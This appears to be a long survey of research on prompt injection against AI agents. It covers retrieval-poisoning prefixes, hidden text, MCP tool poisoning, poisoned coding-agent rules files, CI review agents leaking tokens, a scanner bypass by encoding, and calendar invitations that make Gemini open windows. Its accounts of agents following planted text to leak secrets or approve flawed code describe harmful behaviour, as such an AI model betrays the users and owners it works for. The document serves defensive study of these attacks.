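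Connecting the product with the user's circumstances was more effective than offering help. In the first environment, with GPT-5 also playing the user, the supplier's product won 11.8 per cent of the time under neutral text and 43.8 per cent when the injected text promoted it. Adding the personal connection raised this to 79.9 per cent. Adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0 per cent, even though the agent recommended the product in almost every case. In the third environment, where the assistant already received information about the user automatically, the personal connection raised the win rate only 4.9 percentage points above plain promotion. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replayed saved recommendations to the simulated user, which rejected every version that described the wrong configuration, regardless of length, and accepted 90.7 per cent of those that matched the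 user's needs.

These numbers overstate the harm in some ways. The supplier's product always met the user's core requirements, and in a third of the tasks it was stronger than its rivals on the public facts, so some of these users lost nothing. The users were also language models, which may be easier or harder to persuade than people. The experiment does establish that a supplier can turn an assistant's private knowledge of its user into a sales argument without seeing that knowledge.

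The supplier is still a third party by the usual definition, since he is neither the user nor the agent's developer. But the agent needs his text to learn the product's price and features, whereas it can safely ignore everything a commenter writes. Wang and colleagues argue that permission to publish content about a product doesn't include permission to direct the user's agent. This seems to me to match what users expect, and it gives a usable test, which is that the supplier may describe his product but not decide what the agent recommends.

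It is less clear whether a supplier counts as a third party when the supplier runs a tool that the agent depends on. The user or the developer chose that tool, its code runs whenever the agent calls it, and it receives whatever data the agent passes to it. A supplier whose tool returns a false flight price is a dishonest contractor, and the user would have the same problem without a language model. The supplier acts as a third-party attacker when text from the tool makes the agent use other tools, for example to read the user's mail, because nobody gave the supplier authority over those. The term "third-party" fits less well if the developer builds the tool into the product and vouches for it. In any case, the agent has little evidence for judging the tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious tool servers that an agent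 can't distinguish from legitimate ones.

### Hiding text from people

People and agents often read different versions of the same content. A browser turns a page's source code into a picture, while many agents receive text extracted from the source. An attacker can therefore hide text from people by making it white on white, extremely small or positioned off the screen. He can also put it in a comment in the page source, which browsers don't display, or in metadata, such as the description of an image for blind users. Whether each trick works depends on the software that prepares the page for the model. For example, a program that removes comments also removes any instructions hidden in them, and an agent that works only from screenshots never receives the source.

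Screenshots and other images can also contain hidden text. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, shows an image that looks blank but contains text that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could extract. Hiding text in a document is simpler, because Microsoft Word lets an author mark text as hidden. ChatGPT read such text in an uploaded file and could act on it.

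Park presents these as attacks that need no action by the user, but his demonstrations required someone to act. ChatGPT ran code from a Word file only after someone had switched on code execution in the settings. In another test, a specially written user query triggered an attack in which an agent that Trend Micro had built with unrestricted code execution sent data to an outside server. The demonstrations show that hidden text reaches the model, but they provide little evidence of how often a third party acting alone could exploit it.

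An attacker can also hide text by writing it in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that most programs don't display. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) applies this technique to tool descriptions, so that the version a user approves differs from the version the model reads.

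Hiding the text only keeps people from noticing it. It doesn't make a model more likely to obey, and it may make the attack easier to detect with software that looks for invisible characters. Hiding is also often unnecessary. In the invoice email example, anyone who opened the message could see the malicious paragraph, but the user had asked for a summary so that she wouldn't have to open it.

### Planted text must first be retrieved

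A malicious email in a mailbox of ten thousand messages has no effect until the agent reads it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier tests did not examine whether the agent would find the malicious text. Some put the attack in the latest email and had the user ask about that email, and others used a collection containing only one malicious text.

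Many systems search by meaning. A program called an embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, does the same with the user's query, and returns the K documents whose numbers are most similar to the query's. Call the query q, the injected text p and the embedding model E. An attacker who puts a short prefix x in front of p gets it into the results if

sim(E(q), E(x + p)) > s

where sim measures similarity and s is the similarity of the K-th best honest document. The attacker wants an x that makes the left side as large as possible.

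Chang and colleagues planted one malicious text at a time in 11 standard collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Without a prefix added to help retrieval, it never did. Copying the user's query into the prefix helped somewhat, but on one collection this worked only about 20 per cent of the time. They then searched for better prefixes by generating random ones, scoring them with the embedding model, keeping the best fifth and generating more like them. Prefixes of five to ten tokens achieved near-perfect retrieval on seven of the collections. Finding one cost as little as $0.21 with a commercial embedding model. In a full test on a mailbox with many relevant messages, one poisoned email got a system running GPT-4o to send out the user's login keys in about 80 per cent of trials.

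The zero per cent figure overstates how hard it is to get planted text retrieved. The text in that test was a bare command to answer "Yes", which is relevant to few queries. A real attacker can write a document about the subject and put the command in the middle. The near-perfect figure overstates the risk, because Chang and colleagues tuned each prefix to a query they already knew, on the embedding model they were attacking. Prefixes tuned on a small open model reached the top five on OpenAI's model only 10 per cent of the time, although those tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74 per cent across models.

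On the open web, the attacker also has to get a page into the agent's search results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes that the attacker can publish pages but can't change the ranking or write on high-authority sites such as Wikipedia. The attacker can't know exactly what the agent will search for, so he targets a cluster of related queries. The agent also reads the snippet under each search result's title, so some of the attacker's text may reach the model without the agent opening the page.

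Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured retrieval on live products. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods on subjects with little or no web coverage, such as a claim that small aircraft at an air show are always red. They published one page about each, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page or its content appeared in 31 per cent of 504 answers.

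Where a page was published mattered most. Pages on new sites that hadn't been submitted to Google never appeared. Pages on new sites that had been submitted appeared 14 per cent of the time for Gemini, 30 per cent for Sonar Pro and 43 per cent for ChatGPT. On a domain more than six years old, the rates were 78 per cent for Gemini, 52 per cent for Sonar Pro and 38 per cent for ChatGPT. Adding statistics, citations and other features that are supposed to attract language models made no detectable difference.

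This suggests that a person with a comment box on an established site may reach more agents than the owner of a new hostile site, even though he controls far less text. However, the experiment didn't test comments, and retrieval was easy because the subjects had almost no competing pages and the queries used the planted pages' own terms. Chang and colleagues likewise found that their attack failed mostly where many honest documents closely matched the query. Retrieval doesn't matter when a user asks her agent to summarize a particular page, or all of today's emails, because the agent will read any text an attacker has placed there.

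### Instructions in a tool's description

A tool's supplier can place text in the agent's context before the agent calls any tool. When a user connects a server through MCP, the standard used in the Log-To-Leak attack, the server sends each tool's name and a description in ordinary language, and the harness adds both to the context. The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that put instructions in these descriptions.

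Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MCPTox* with 353 tools from 45 real servers. In each test, they added one poisoned tool to the agent's list and gave the agent an ordinary request. One poisoned tool was described as a security check that required the agent to read the user's private login key before any file operation. When the user asked for a new file, the agent read the key with a legitimate file tool, and the poisoned tool never ran. This helps the attacker because a call to a familiar tool looks less suspicious and a newly added tool may lack permission to do the damage itself.

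On average, the attacks succeeded in 36.5 per cent of valid responses across 20 model settings. The highest success rate was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and every model refused less than 3 per cent of the time. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are now out of date.

An injection has to be written differently for a tool description than for a tool result. When Wang and colleagues moved injections written for tool results into tool descriptions, they almost never worked. The researchers attribute this to the model reading a description before it has a task, so a bare command gives it no occasion to act. Besides the command, an effective description specifies when to act and gives a plausible reason. *MCP-ITP* (2026), a framework that automatically generates attacks through tool descriptions, treats tool poisoning as a separate class of threat because of this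 difference.

Users can inspect a description before they approve a tool, but attackers can get around this check in several ways. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, lists instructions that the approval screen doesn't show and characters that disguise malicious text. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes the "rug pull", in which a supplier changes the description after users have come to trust the tool. It also describes tools that take a legitimate tool's name and claim to be a newer version of it.

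There is less evidence that suppliers were doing this in practice. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports only six suspicious descriptions in the public registry mcp.so, four of which were demonstrations. One of the six contained an instruction for the model to mark an email as handled after finishing its current task. An honest developer might well write the same instruction to make two of their own tools work together, so it is hard to identify a poisoned description from its wording alone.

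### What threat models usually exclude

Published threat models mostly agree on what a third-party attacker can't do. Maloyan and Namiot assume the attacker can't change the system prompt, intercept the main channel between user and agent, or reach the user's machine except through what the agent exposes. In the shopping benchmark, Wang and colleagues also rule out changes to the store's infrastructure, the agent's code and the browser's state. Chang and colleagues let the attacker add one item to a collection but not see the rest.

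The usual reason for these limits is realism, since an attacker who can rewrite the system prompt or run code on the developer's servers has already broken in and can do most of what he wants without fooling a model. A success rate obtained with those powers would also be a poor measure of the danger from someone who posts a review. But a successful injection can give an attacker some of the access that these threat models initially deny him. Tenable's researchers, for example, used a blog comment to get ChatGPT to save a malicious memory, which was then included in the system prompt of later sessions.

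Threat models for prompt injection also tend to exclude ordinary false content, as Piet and colleagues' definition does. The pages about red aircraft fall into this category, since they contained no instructions and a person searching for the claim might have believed them. The exclusion is open to question, because someone who sees a list of search results can tell that only one obscure site mentions the claim, whereas a model's answer may hide this. Guerra and colleagues found that only 26.8 per cent of the answers that cited or used the planted content included any warning or expression of doubt.

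## How does the threat look for coding agents?

A coding agent routinely runs code on its user's machine, because its job includes installing packages, starting programs and running tests. An attacker who can steer the agent with text may therefore be able to run code there too.

A developer's machine also contains credentials worth stealing. Server login keys and cloud access tokens are often stored in ordinary files, and the agent's commands usually run with the developer's own permissions.

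Coding agents work in two settings, and the same attack looks quite different in each. In one, a developer gives the agent a task in an editor or terminal and stays more or less present while it works. In the other, the agent runs unattended in a project's automated pipeline and starts whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

| | On a developer's machine | In an automated pipeline |
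|---|---|---|
| Who can write? | Authors of the rule files, templates and packages she copies; anyone who can comment on an issue she asks about | On a public repository, usually anyone with an account |
| What makes the agent read? | Her request, or the files the editor loads with the project | A new issue, comment or pull request |
| What can it do? | Almost anything she can do from a command line | Run commands on a temporary machine, post comments and sometimes change the repository |
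| How does data or damage get out? | A network request, a commit, or malicious code that she runs later | A public comment, a log, a commit, or a favourable review of bad code |
| What does the user see? | A request for approval, or a list of commands scrolling past | Perhaps nothing until she reads the agent's comment |

### Instruction files

Many repositories contain files written for coding agents. Cursor, a code editor built around an agent, reads a project's rules files. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. A typical file contains instructions on how to name things, which libraries to use and how to run the tests. Developers want the agent to obey these instructions so they don't have to repeat them in every request.

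This is why a coding agent can't follow the rule "ignore instructions found in data". The email assistant in the earlier example could ignore every command in the emails and still summarize them well. A coding agent that did the same would break the project's conventions, skip its documented installation steps, and be unable to do much with bug reports, which are often requests for work from strangers.

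A workable rule for when to follow an instruction file has to depend on who wrote it and whether the project's owner accepted it, which the model can't tell from the text. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *GitInject* that once the harness loads an instruction file from a stranger's copy of a project, the model can't distinguish it from one the owner wrote. They also argue that developers can't simply let the agent disregard such files, because the files would then be of little use. The number of places to put such instructions is also growing. During their study, it expanded from Markdown files to files that define custom commands, and then to custom tools written in Python and TypeScript, although they didn't test those newer routes.

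Reading the file before accepting it helps only if the reader can see all of it. Isbarov and colleagues cite a 2025 attack, the Rules File Backdoor, that used invisible characters to hide instructions from human reviewers.

### A poisoned rules file, step by step

Developers often copy rules files from each other. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took rules files from a public collection with more than 33,000 GitHub stars and tested what happens when someone adds a malicious paragraph to them.

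1. The attacker publishes a rules file full of sensible advice for some common kind of project. He adds a paragraph that describes a task, labels it as a compulsory first step and gives debugging as the reason.
2. A developer copies the file into her project. It is long, and she doesn't check every line.
3. She asks her editor to refactor the code, meaning to reorganize it without changing what it does, according to the rules.
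4. The editor adds the file to the model's context as guidance for the project. The model plans to do the compulsory step first and works out which commands would accomplish it.
5. The editor runs those commands with her permissions. Then the agent gets on with the refactoring.

In one demonstration, the extra paragraph contained a request to send every API key in the code to an outside server. An API key is a password that one program uses to log in to another. Cursor replied that it would do this for debugging, and wrote a search for the keys and a command to upload them.

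For the full experiment, Liu and colleagues took 314 malicious tasks from Atomic Red Team, an open collection of small attacks that companies run against their own Linux machines to check their security software. The tasks cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. The researchers removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration" from the task descriptions. In most cases the rules file described the task without giving the command, so the model had to write it.

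They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with five rules files, each paired with a real open-source project, and set both editors to run commands without asking. With Cursor choosing its own model, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 per cent of tasks across the five projects. On one TypeScript project they also compared editors and models:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate (314 tasks) |
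|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model was noticeably safer in Copilot than in Cursor, so something about the editor matters too, though the experiment can't say what.

These figures overstate attackers' success somewhat, because an attack counted as successful if the editor ran a command matching the malicious task, whether or not the command achieved anything. In a sample checked by hand, 89.6 per cent of the successes had carried out the whole action. The tasks also vary a lot in seriousness. Success was 91.1 per cent for "discovery", which includes harmless-looking actions like listing the machine's environment variables, 68.2 per cent for getting at credentials and 55.6 per cent for sending data out, though that last group had only nine tasks.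 The models date from mid-2025, so 84 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the current rate.

Whether Cursor obeyed the paragraph depended on its framing. In a smaller test with 20 tasks, Cursor carried out 15 with the original wording, 17 when only the debugging excuse was removed, and none when only the compulsory heading was removed. So Cursor wasn't obeying just any sentence in the file, but this is only mildly reassuring, since the attacker chooses the framing and can test it on his own copy of Cursor.

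### Does asking for approval help?

In all of these tests, the agent could run commands without the developer's confirmation. Liu and colleagues say this is common, because approving every command is tedious. But requiring confirmation doesn't remove the threat.

The attacker can have the agent write the malicious command into the program instead of running it. Liu and colleagues tried this with all 314 tasks on a Python project, and in 277 cases the main file then contained malicious code of the kind requested. Their attack also told the agent to run the file, but that wasn't necessary, since the developer will probably run her own program eventually and no dialog will ask her to confirm.

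The agent may also be able to change the approval setting. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw that let Copilot edit its own configuration. Text injected into an issue or a code comment presented a settings change as part of a bug fix, and the new setting automatically approved all later tool calls. Microsoft patched this in August 2025 by requiring users to turn on automatic approval themselves.

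Even a dialog that works properly may give inaccurate information, as when Claude Code attributed an attacker's forged comment to the project's maintainer.

### What the developer asks for

Liu and colleagues also varied the developer's request by rephrasing it, leaving out any mention of the rules and, in one version, asking for a rewrite of the project's README file instead. Cursor carried out 15 to 19 of the 20 malicious tasks each time. This makes sense because the editor reads the rules file whatever the developer asks for.

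*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences with another kind of poison. Its attacker can change any file in a repository, for example by getting a malicious pull request accepted or stealing a contributor's account. The attacker plants code in a configuration file, a test file, or a separate script that one of those files calls, and the code sends a secret to an outside server.

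The researchers poisoned 20 real projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four tasks in each. They varied the phrasing of the request in four ways, the extra instructions supplied with it in three and the planting of the code in two, which makes 1,920 runs. Codex could run anything it liked. The share of runs in which the secret reached the attacker depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Attack success rate |
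|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Part of the explanation is that an agent asked to run the tests will run malicious code in them, while an agent fixing a bug may never get to it. But even among runs in which the agent had read the poisoned file, it warned the user less often when running tests (11.3 per cent) than during installations (35.7 per cent). In the JavaScript project axios, for instance, Codex warned about a suspicious installation step while setting up the project. When asked to run the tests, it treated the poisoned file as an ordinary part of the test suite and kept fixing and rerunning it.

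It is debatable whether this is prompt injection. The planted material is code that doesn't need to persuade the model of anything. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would have lost the same secret, so the attack would fall outside Piet and colleagues' definition, which excludes content that would also fool a person or a conventional program. The study in effect measures whether an agent notices malicious code on the developer's behalf, and when running tests it mostly didn't.

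The phrasing of the user's request affected the attack's success much less than the task did. To get realistic styles, Zhu and colleagues collected screenshots of people's requests to coding agents from X and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and sorted 635 of them into 15 styles. Very short, underspecified requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by 29 per cent compared with the standard wording (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 49 per cent). Requests full of typos seemed to raise the success rate slightly, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

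I wouldn't put much weight on the result for short requests. The researchers picked the three styles that had differed most in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also give two incompatible explanations: that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and so finds the poison, and that it does less work and so never reaches it. The one pair of runs they describe in detail fits the second. The standard request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, and the short one to 37 tool calls and two test commands. If that is the reason, shorter requests are safer only because the agent does less work, including less testing.

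Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn users more often but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks. Many warnings came after the malicious code had already run. The pattern across tasks also appeared with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which had the lowest attack success rates of the four setups tested.

### From a public issue into private repositories

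An attacker can reach an agent that reads issues without getting a file into the project. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on users who had connected an agent to GitHub through its official MCP server. The server let the agent read and write in every repository that the user's access token covered, public or private.

In the demonstration, the user has several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The attacker opens an issue on the Pacman project, disguised as a friendly complaint that the project's author deserves more recognition. The issue asks for a new section about him, based on the descriptions of all his other repositories.

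The user then asks Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent reads the complaint, opens the private repositories, writes the section and submits it as a pull request to the Pacman project, where everyone can read it. The pull request reveals the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and his salary.

Willison observed in his short commentary *GitHub MCP Exploited* that one tool here supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It read the stranger's text, had access to private data and could publish the result.

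Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server. The server only did what the token allowed, but the token covered every repository when the user's request concerned only one. Hardy's compiler had a very similar problem. It could write to the billing file because it had permission to write to the whole directory.

Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. In this attack, an agent confined to the Pacman project would have had nothing private to leak. The limit also blocks legitimate work across several repositories. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such limits, but the idea doesn't depend on its product.

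Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The demonstration is a single successful attack, so it doesn't show how often a model would follow the instructions in the issue. It does show that an ordinary request about a public project can put private ones at risk.

### Agents that review strangers' code

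The Pacman attack required the user to ask about the issues, but many projects now run agents in continuous integration pipelines, which are programs that start automatically when someone proposes a change. On GitHub, a workflow file specifies which event starts the agent, what goes into its prompt and which tools it gets. GitHub then runs the workflow on a temporary machine called a runner. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that mentioned Anthropic's agent for these pipelines, 2,200 that mentioned OpenAI's and 1,600 that mentioned Google's.

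An attacker can start such an agent by opening a pull request. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test what the attacker can do from there. For each run, it creates a real repository, installs a real workflow, submits the malicious contribution, checks what happened and deletes the repository. The researchers tried 11 attacks on five workflows using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Of the 23 combinations in which the attack applied to the workflow, 15 worked on at least one of the models tested.

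| What the attacker wants | Combinations in which it worked |
|---|---|
| Steal an access token or API key | 5 of 10 |
| Get the reviewer to overlook malicious code | 5 of 6 |
| Find out about private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 of 4 |

In the last and crudest attack, the attacker fills a pull request description to GitHub's maximum length and tries to get the model to write an enormous answer. Each pull request cost the owner $1.11 when Claude Opus 4.7 complied and $0.32 when it refused, and cost the attacker nothing.

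An attacker can also target the agent's judgement as a code reviewer, without using commands or stolen keys. In one attack, the attacker proposes a security module for a web application. The module compares secret tokens in a way that leaks information through timing, but he claims in a comment that it prevents such leaks. He also adds an instruction file, where he writes that another team reviews such comparisons and that the agent shouldn't report them. Claude wrote that the comparisons were fine and raised only issues unrelated to security. Without the instruction file, it caught the flaw.

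### Giving strangers the wrong level of trust

The attacker's text can reach the model in two ways here, and neither marks it as data from a stranger.

Some workflows use a prompt template that GitHub fills in with the pull request's title or description before the model starts. A stranger who opens a pull request can therefore put text into the user's message, where it gets the same level of trust as the user's own words.

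Coding agents give instruction files more authority than other text. To review a pull request, the runner first downloads the project with the proposed changes applied. If the changes include a new CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the agent's software loads the file as guidance from the operator, meaning whoever set up the agent. This lets the attacker instruct the agent reviewing the pull request before anyone has accepted it.

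Excluding the attack on the owner's bill, six of nine models resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue. Seven of the nine obeyed both attacks delivered through an instruction file. In one comparison, the researchers asked three Gemini models to recover the project's Gemini API key. None did so in five attempts when the request was in the pull request description, but all three did so every time when it was in GEMINI.md.

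These flaws are partly in the configuration. Even a model that never confused its roles, and always ranked the operator above the user and the user above tool results, would follow the attacker's GEMINI.md, because the harness presents it as the operator's. Training models to respect roles better doesn't help when the software assigns the wrong role.

Other settings determine whether a model that follows injected instructions can do any damage. GitHub's standard step for downloading a project saves an access token in a file on the runner, and some of the attacks had the agent read the token and post it in a comment. One line in the workflow stops the step from saving the token. Google's workflow already had that line, so there was no saved token to steal.

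Another planned attack hid instructions in a failing test's error message, which a Claude workflow passed to the agent so it could fix the code. The agent followed the instructions in all five runs when the researchers submitted the change from the repository owner's account. When they submitted it as outsiders, the instructions never reached the agent. The workflow didn't start because GitHub leaves out a piece of information the workflow needed.

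This also makes ordinary benchmarks a poor guide to these pipelines. Isbarov and colleagues adapted their attacks to AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, and compared the results with real runs. Of the 14 attacks that worked in real runs, 10 failed in AgentDojo, mostly because its simulated command line had no saved tokens to find. Another 8 attacks succeeded in AgentDojo but were among the 55 that failed in real runs. AgentDojo's creators never meant it to simulate GitHub, so these mismatches limit where it can be used but aren't errors in the benchmark.

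Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks through instruction files, while older models from the same companies followed them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both, so a project's owner can't assume that the next model will solve the problem.

Isbarov and colleagues ran each combination only five times per model, and five failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate as high as 43 per cent. Google's published workflow starts on an event for which GitHub withholds the project's secrets from outsiders' pull requests. The researchers replaced it with another event, which Google documents with a security warning, so the theft of the Gemini key doesn't apply to the default set-up. They also tested only agents that start without a maintainer's approval. They have since reported the flaws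 to the companies, which may have fixed some of them.

Changing the workflow stopped many of the attacks, but some changes also limited what the agent could do. The researchers tested several changes against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary reviewing tasks. Not saving the token cut the successful attacks from nine to six and affected none of the ordinary tasks. Taking away the command line left five successful attacks, and deleting Markdown files before the review left three, but in each case the agent could no longer do one of the ordinary tasks. Refusing to start the agent for outsiders stopped all nine attacks, but it also meant that outsiders got no review.

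Attacks on the agent's judgement are the hardest to prevent by limiting its tools, because they require only its ordinary ability to write a review. Stopping the agent from merging code by itself helps only if a human also reads the code, and a human who trusts the agent's favourable review may not read it.

### Flaws in the vendors' own review agents

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published similar attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, some developed with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. In each case, text in an issue or pull request got the agent to collect secrets from the machine it was running on and publish them on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need his own server.

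Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which looks for security flaws in pull requests, inserted the pull request's title directly into its prompt. Guan used the title to make the agent run commands, and the agent then posted the stolen keys as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action similarly published its own API key in reply to an issue.

GitHub protected its Copilot agent better. It removed secrets from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a token, and blocked most network connections. Guan got past all three defenses. The secrets were still available in other programs on the same machine, a simple encoding hid them from the scanner, and the agent could publish them by submitting code to GitHub, as it does in normal use.

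The Copilot attack also hid its instructions from the user in a comment in the issue's source. A maintainer would see a harmless debugging request and assign it to Copilot herself. The other two attacks could start without anyone on the project doing anything.

Guan says Anthropic paid him $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the same amounts. The payments aren't a good measure of severity, since Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but paid the least. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it after he sent more evidence.

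As with GitInject, a project's exposure depends on its settings. GitHub doesn't normally give secrets to workflows started by pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, but some projects choose to allow it. Anthropic told Guan that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and added security advice to the documentation. That position is defensible if projects only use the agent on code from people they trust, but public projects get much of their code from strangers. The 2026 incident at Cline, which makes another coding agent, began with this kind of weakness.

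The fixes were narrow. Anthropic blocked the one command Guan had used to find the secrets, and Guan says other commands would work too. He told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings to its agent's system prompt without changing which tools the agent could use. He recommends giving a review agent only the tools it needs, and an agent that reads code and comments on it may not need a command line.

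## How does the threat look for calendar and email assistants?

Strangers can get text to an email or calendar assistant more easily than to a coding agent, because anyone who knows the user's address can put text into her account. Strangers' text usually reaches a coding agent because a developer copied a file or opened her project to contributors.

Getting the user to trigger the attack is just as easy. People ask an assistant what is on their calendar today or whether any email needs a reply, so the attacker can expect such a question without knowing anything about the user's work. To answer it, the assistant fetches the attacker's text along with the user's private messages and appointments, often in a single tool result. Two of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta therefore hold as soon as the user connects the account, and the attacker needs only a way to get the data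 out.

In a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, 36 per cent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 27 per cent to their calendars, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

| | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write? | Anyone who knows the address | Anyone who knows the address, unless the user has restricted invitations |
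| What makes the assistant read? | A request to summarize, search or answer mail | A question about her schedule |
| What can it do? | Search her mail and often her files; in some products, send messages or open web pages | Create, change and delete events; in some products, control other apps and devices at home |
| How does data or damage get out? | A sent message, a web request, or an image in the assistant's answer | An event that the attacker can read, a web page opened on her phone, or a device at home |
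| What does the user see? | A normal summary, perhaps with a broken image | A normal list of appointments, perhaps with one odd title |

### Getting onto the calendar

The most detailed study of invitation attacks, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025), describes attacks on the web and mobile apps of Google's Gemini and on the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. The attacker knows the victim's email address and can send an email or an invitation, or share a file, but is not an expert in attacking machine-learning systems.

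A Google Calendar setting determines whether an attacker's invitation appears on the calendar before the user responds. The calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from senders the user knows, or only after the user has replied. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. Google warns that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. That option also doesn't block invitations from a spouse, a boss or a former friend, all of whom the researchers count among the likely attackers.

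Ordinary criminals also send malicious calendar invitations. Help Net Security's *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (2026) reports that Check Point, which sells email security, counted a few thousand emails with such invitations a month in April 2026, more than 118,000 in September, and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. These were phishing attacks on people, mostly with links to fake sign-in pages, not prompt injection. Email and calendars use different protocols, so an event can stay on the calendar after a filter has quarantined the email that brought it. An assistant that reads the calendar would then still read the event's contents.

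### From an invitation to an open window

In one demonstration, Nassi and colleagues used an invitation to open internet-connected windows in an apartment.

1. The attacker sends the user an invitation with the injected text in its title. The text starts by imitating the markers that would end a list of events, so that the rest looks like new instructions rather than part of an appointment. Those instructions cast Gemini as the agent that controls the home. They tell it to do nothing until the user writes something like "thanks", and then to open the window.
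2. Google Calendar adds the event to her calendar.
3. She asks Gemini about her meetings. The main model, called the orchestrator, passes the question to a Calendar agent, which returns the events with their titles.
4. Gemini lists the events, and nothing else happens.
5. She thanks it. The orchestrator, which still has the title in its context, calls the Google Home agent, and the window opens.

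The delay between steps 3 and 5 gets around two of Gemini's guardrails. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its context private and passed on only its output. The Calendar agent therefore could not call the Home agent, but its output included the attacker's title, so the instructions reached the orchestrator. By the time the orchestrator acted on them, the latest message in the conversation was a polite one from the user. A defence that checks only what an agent does immediately after reading outside content would miss this.

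The attack doesn't depend on good manners, either. In two other demonstrations the attacker's text named almost any English word as the cue.

Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the user has to ask about her meetings, but she would have done that anyway. They tested only their own accounts and report no success rates, so the demonstrations show what was possible on a product in public use but not how reliably it worked.

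### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The study groups its 14 scenarios by how far the attack spreads beyond the text that started it. Short-term context poisoning changes what the assistant tells the user in the current session. Long-term memory poisoning does the same through saved memories, as in Tenable's attack on ChatGPT. In tool misuse, the attacker uses the tools available to the agent that read the text, for example to delete events. Automatic agent invocation activates a different agent, as in the window example. Automatic app invocation starts other apps on the user's phone and works only on Android.

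| Class | Scenario | Risk before defences | Risk after defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive content | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
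| | Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching lights on or off | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file to the phone | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user through Zoom | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
| | Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |

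Stealing the meeting details took two invitations. The first got Gemini to include in its answer a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings. The second got Gemini to open that address when the user said thanks, which sent six titles to a server that logged every request.

Nassi and colleagues name invitations, emails and shared documents as channels for injection. Every injected text they print is an invitation title or an email subject, so the evidence on documents is thinner. They also didn't run new demonstrations of all 14 scenarios. They rely on another researcher's earlier work for disinformation, infer phishing from the spam attack, and describe the worm as an extension of the email theft but didn't build it.

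### Scoring the open window

The risk ratings combine likelihood and impact, using a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The window attack scores as follows:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop or phone is enough |
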